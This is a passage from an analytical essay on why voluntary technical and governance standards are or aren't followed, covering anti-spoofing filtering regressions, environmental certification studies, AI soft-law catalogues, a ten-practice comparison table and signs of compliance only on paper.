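The researchers estimated the share of each provider's addresses from which forged packets could escape. They combined Spoofer results with weekly scans for misconfigured devices, and counted a block of 256 addresses as exposed if even one address in it let a forged packet out. The median provider's exposed share was 0.12%. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers could test only blocks that contained a volunteer or a suitable device.

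They then fitted a regression, which estimates how the exposed share differs between providers that are alike in every measured respect but one. Suppose two providers have the same number of customers and addresses, work in equally developed countries and so on, but only one registers its routes in RPKI, the cryptographic database. The model's coefficient for registering is −0.313. The model predicts the logarithm of the exposed share, so the coefficient needs converting before anyone reads it as a percentage:

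exposed share if registered ÷ exposed share if not = e^(−0.313) ≈ 0.73

The provider that registers would have about 27% less exposed space. (Lone and colleagues give 31.3% because they read the coefficient directly as a percentage.) The estimate is imprecise, since anything from about 1% to 46% less would fit the data. The difference is no longer statistically significant when the model adds price and revenue, which limits it to the 182 providers with financial data. Registering a route does not stop forged packets. Lone and colleagues treat it as a sign that a provider is willing to spend effort on security that mostly benefits others.

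Among about 96% of the providers, those that announced more separate blocks of addresses tended to have a larger exposed share. Each block is one more entry for engineers to keep up to date in their filters. This agrees with the later trial, in which simpler networks, those with fewer border routers, closed their gaps sooner. Revenue and subscription prices made no detectable difference, so richer providers don't seem to filter more thoroughly, though the missing financial data make this a weak test. Providers tended to have about 15% less exposed space for each additional point their country scored on the UN's ten-point index of digital development.

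The model's R-squared is 0.495, so it accounts for about half of the variation between providers. Part of this comes from how the exposed share is calculated. One leaky block makes up 2.6% of the address space of a provider with 10,000 addresses, but 0.026% for a provider with a million. Size would therefore predict the exposed share even if large and small providers filtered equally well. Address space and subscriber numbers alone give an R-squared of 0.333. With the other measures at their median, the coefficients imply that a provider with twice as many addresses has a little over half the exposed share, close to the half expected if both had the same number of known leaks.

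Another strong predictor has a similar problem. Providers with twice as many "amplifiers" (servers that attackers can trick into sending large replies to a victim) had about 29% more exposed space. Lone and colleagues interpret amplifiers as a sign of poor maintenance. But their count includes open DNS resolvers, which look up web addresses for anyone who asks, and the scans for missing filters used misconfigured machines of this type, so a provider with more of them gave the researchers more chances to find a missing filter.

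All 250 providers had at least one observed failure, so the model can explain how much such providers leave unfiltered, but not why others filter everything. Tests also found a working filter in parts of the networks of 149 providers. Most of the 250 had evidently filtered somewhere and not finished, which makes it less likely that their main obstacle was not knowing about the practice.

Lone and colleagues left MANRS membership out of the model because only 16 of the 250 were members. They took the small number as a hint that joining helps, but they don't report how many providers without an observed gap were members, so we can't tell whether 16 is low.

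### Which organisations follow through

A provider with gaps in its filtering may never have promised to filter. Studies of environmental rules address compliance on paper more directly, because they examine which organisations act on the commitments they have made.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had committed to policing their own compliance were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

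It seems odd that surveillance helps but an explicit threat does not. One explanation is that a threat changes who signs, by bringing in firms that sign only to escape it. Firms that would have signed anyway may be no less sincere. Another is that people put less effort into a duty that is forced on them, which would be a reason to threaten less. These explanations call for different policies, but it is hard to tell which is right by comparing facilities that chose whether to commit. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on an organisation's sense of obligation but can't replace enforcement. Their result on poor compliers gives reason to doubt that voluntary guidance will reform the worst performers, who are usually the reason for writing it.

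ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. To be certified, a firm must satisfy an outside auditor that it has certain procedures, such as setting environmental targets and reviewing them. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of 45 certified Greek firms, notes that certification doesn't always improve environmental performance, and that earlier research attributes this to firms keeping the standard separate from their daily business. Certified sites as a group have not clearly outperformed uncertified ones, but sites that implemented the standard thoroughly have. This doesn't prove that the standard works when followed, because good managers may both implement standards well and pollute less for other reasons. Still, a customer can learn little about a firm's environmental performance from the certificate alone.

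*Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that ISO-certified firms in China chose their level of compliance strategically, depending on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, what sanctions they expected from customers, and their own capabilities. Firms with the same certificate could therefore be doing quite different amounts of work. The Greek study adds that outside pressure may not have a steady effect. Weak pressure might lead a firm to obtain the certificate without changing its operations, in which case it would produce more symbolic compliance than no pressure.

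### How many AI documents have any mechanism

Few documents about AI come with an outside check of this sort. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, of Arizona State University, catalogued 634 soft law programmes for AI published between 2001 and 2019. They report in *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings, that about 30% publicly mention an enforcement or implementation mechanism.

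That 30%, or roughly 190, is a generous count of how many programmes have enforcement. *Soft law 2.0*, which describes the same catalogue, lists mechanisms that include employee training, an internal committee, a "champion" for the issue and third-party verification. An organisation can adopt most of these without anyone outside finding out whether its practice changed. Recommendations, strategies and principles made up 79% of the catalogue, while certification and similar voluntary programmes made up only 2.5%. However, some programmes may have had mechanisms that they didn't publicise, and the catalogue ends before AI companies began to publish safety frameworks.

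The catalogue describes texts, so it can't show whether programmes with a mechanism changed more behaviour. Marchant argues in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that soft law works better when people regard it as legitimate and when it has credible indirect enforcement. His example is stem cell research, where journals require authors to follow the field's standards, so a scientist who ignores them has trouble publishing. This kind of enforcement doesn't require a government, but somebody has to control something the document's readers want.

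### Ten practices compared

The table compares ten practices on the conditions that theory and the studies above suggest should matter. Two practices appear twice because they became required partway through. The uptake column comes from measurements, and the other entries are judgements.

| Practice | Private benefit | Cost | Precision of text | Visible to outsiders | Tools or defaults | Threat of sanction | Uptake |
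|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering forged traffic (BCP 38) | Low | Medium to high | High | Low | Weak | None | Partial, little changed since 2006 |
| Registering routes in RPKI | Medium | Low | High | High | Good | Weak | Over half of IPv4 routes by 2024 |
| Encrypting websites (HTTPS) | Medium | Low | High | High | Good | Browser warnings | High |
| Modern password rules | Medium | Low | High | High | Some | None | 13% of 120 top sites met all criteria |
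| Security contacts for devices, 2023 | Low | Low | High | High | Some | Fines announced | 24% of makers |
| Security contacts for devices, 2025 | Low | Low | High | High | Some | Fines in the UK | 41% of makers |
| DMARC in US agencies, 2017 | Medium | Medium | High | High | Some | None | About 20% of domains |
| DMARC in US agencies, 2018 | Medium | Medium | High | High | Some | Binding order | 74% to 85% of domains |
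| Obeying robots.txt (AI crawlers) | None | Medium | High | Medium | Good | Weak | Mixed, worst for strict requests |
| Publishing an AI safety framework | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Some | Possible laws | 12 of 20 signatories, 3 before signing |
| Halting AI work at a risk threshold | Low | Very high | Low | Low | None | None | 6 of 20 put it fully in writing; some later retreated |
| OECD AI Principles, among developers | Varies | Varies | Low | Low | Some | None | Unknown |

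HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic between a website and its visitors, is the clearest success. A site needs a digital certificate to use it. Lone and colleagues credit much of the spread of HTTPS to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues certificates free and supplies software that installs them in a few steps. By 2020, Let's Encrypt served more than 180 million websites. The major browsers had also begun to warn visitors that unencrypted sites were insecure, which made neglecting HTTPS embarrassing. Since this happened at about the same time as HTTPS became easier to adopt, we can't tell from this case which change did more.

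Route registration also has a simple tool. RIPE, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe and some neighbouring regions, lets operators sign their routes through a web page. BCP 38 has no equivalent. Lone and colleagues explain that a filtering tool would have to keep up with changing routes and each operator's contracts, and a mistake could cut off paying customers. They doubt that providers would trust such a tool unless major companies tested and backed it. Engineering may therefore explain the difference in uptake between the two practices as much as motives do.

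Outsiders can punish a network only for behavior they can trace to it. In 2018 two companies that carried traffic for the network Bitcanal disconnected it after it had repeatedly hijacked other people's routes, and several internet exchanges removed it too, though no law required them to. The victims of a hijack can see which network announced their addresses, but the victim of a flood of forged packets usually can't tell where they came from. Making forged packets easier to trace would therefore help BCP 38, partly by making sanctions possible.

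The two pairs of rows are the best evidence in the table, because little changed within each pair except the threat of sanction. Uptake of DMARC rose much more than uptake of security contacts, perhaps because the US order bound every agency counted, while the UK law covers only makers that sell in Britain.

Several cases don't fit this pattern. Password rules have nearly the same profile as route registration, yet few of the most popular websites followed them. RPKI has spread widely without a serious penalty, so adoption doesn't always require a threat. Filtering has almost every disadvantage, yet most of the networks that Spoofer's volunteers tested had no known gap. Eight Seoul signatories published no framework, though writing one takes little effort and anybody can see that it's missing.

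Visibility affects the measurement of a practice as well as its adoption. AI companies' low scores for protecting model weights, for example, reflect only what Wang and colleagues could find in the companies' publications. All the practices in the table with clearly high uptake are easy to observe, perhaps partly because nobody could have established high uptake for the others.

### Signs of compliance on paper

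A few observable signs can help someone judge a single organisation, where a regression isn't possible, though none of them proves bad faith.

The easiest way to check for real adoption is to try using what the document asks for. Casio's form for reporting security flaws, for example, wouldn't open. A web form can break by accident, but one that still doesn't work months after someone has complained is stronger evidence of compliance only on paper, because a company that actually handled reports would notice that none were arriving.

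Results may also depend on who chose the test, since MANRS members did better in the Spoofer tests that they probably ran on themselves. If an organisation does well only when it picks the place and time, the result is weak evidence of how it ordinarily works. Because some Chinese firms adjusted their compliance to their customers' monitoring, a buyer could vary how much warning it gives before inspections and see whether the results vary too.

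Where records exist, their dates can help distinguish real adoption from compliance on paper. A risk assessment that staff complete after managers have fixed a model's release date comes too late to change much, like the ARRIVE checklist. One or two late assessments may have innocent explanations, but if none has ever come early enough to affect a decision, staff are probably completing them only for the record.

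A written rule may also have no one responsible for carrying it out. The Future of Life Institute's experts found no procedure connecting xAI's risk thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses several systems of AI governance, notes that under AI companies' voluntary commitments, no outside body takes over if a company's internal safety governance fails or its key people leave, as happened at OpenAI in 2024. An auditor could ask who can stop a release, and then ask that person for an example of one they stopped.

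The same paper observes that AI companies decide for themselves what their safety policies cover and revise their commitments unilaterally. Narrow coverage is easy to miss. For example, Citizen's policy on security flaws covered its smartwatch's app but not the watch itself. Revisions are harder to interpret, but it helps to check whether the company replaced a deleted commitment with an equally demanding one.

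These signs can mislead. US agencies seem to have dealt with most of their harder email domains eventually, but in 2018 an observer could reasonably have concluded that they were securing unused domains only to improve their figures. A second inspection is usually more informative than the first, because a single inspection often can't show whether an organisation is pretending to comply or is halfway through adopting a practice.

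### Few cases, coded after the fact

A sceptic could object that ten practices are far too few to support a pattern with six conditions. Even if each condition could only be high or low, there would be 64 possible combinations. The conditions also tend to occur together. A precise instruction is easier to check from outside, and a practice that takes little effort is easier to build into a tool. The table therefore can't show what precision does on its own.

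The coding is a more serious problem, because ratings are easy to adjust when one already knows the outcome. The table rates the private benefit of the password rules as medium, but one could argue for "low", because the harm from a break-in falls largely on users. A low rating would make the websites' slow uptake much less puzzling. Since both ratings are defensible, it is easy to make the scheme fit exceptions like this one, so it hasn't been tested very hard.

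The research may also miss successes that drew little attention, because researchers tend to study practices that they can measure and that somebody is worried about. Existing databases don't fill this gap. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* points out that indices of AI governance mostly count laws, strategies and frameworks. The OECD's index, for example, combines 28 indicators of whether governments have carried out policies and have the capacity to do so, but doesn't track whether the policies achieve their goals.

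For these reasons, the table should carry less weight than the studies that follow the same organisations through a change. The email and device cases are enough to support the conclusion that requirements raise uptake of visible practices, even without the other rows. The claims about precision and private benefit depend much more on comparing unlike things. They are reasonable guesses that agree with what operators and engineers report, but a few well-chosen new cases could overturn them.

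Researchers could get better evidence by drawing a random sample from the catalogue of 634 programmes, having one team code the conditions from the texts alone, and having another measure uptake without seeing the codes. Roughly 190 programmes mention a mechanism and 440 don't, which would be enough to compare similar programmes. Researchers would still need to match them on who wrote them and for whom, because programmes with a mechanism may have had more determined authors to begin with. Measuring uptake would also be expensive, and it might be impossible for the vaguer principles, which would itself be a useful finding.

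Another remedy is to code a document before anyone knows whether people will follow it. A suitable case, described by the Federation of American Scientists, is EO 14409, a US executive order from June 2026. It asked companies to let the federal government assess unreleased frontier models up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access. The review is voluntary, and the order forbids mandatory licensing. Most large American developers will probably submit their models, because the request is precise, complying costs them fairly little, and the government, whose goodwill they want, can see whether they comply. Postponing a release because of what the assessors found is probably much rarer, since it would be expensive and hard for the public to observe. If companies regularly postponed releases after bad assessments, without a new law or contract requiring it, cost and visibility would matter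 less than the ten practices suggest.
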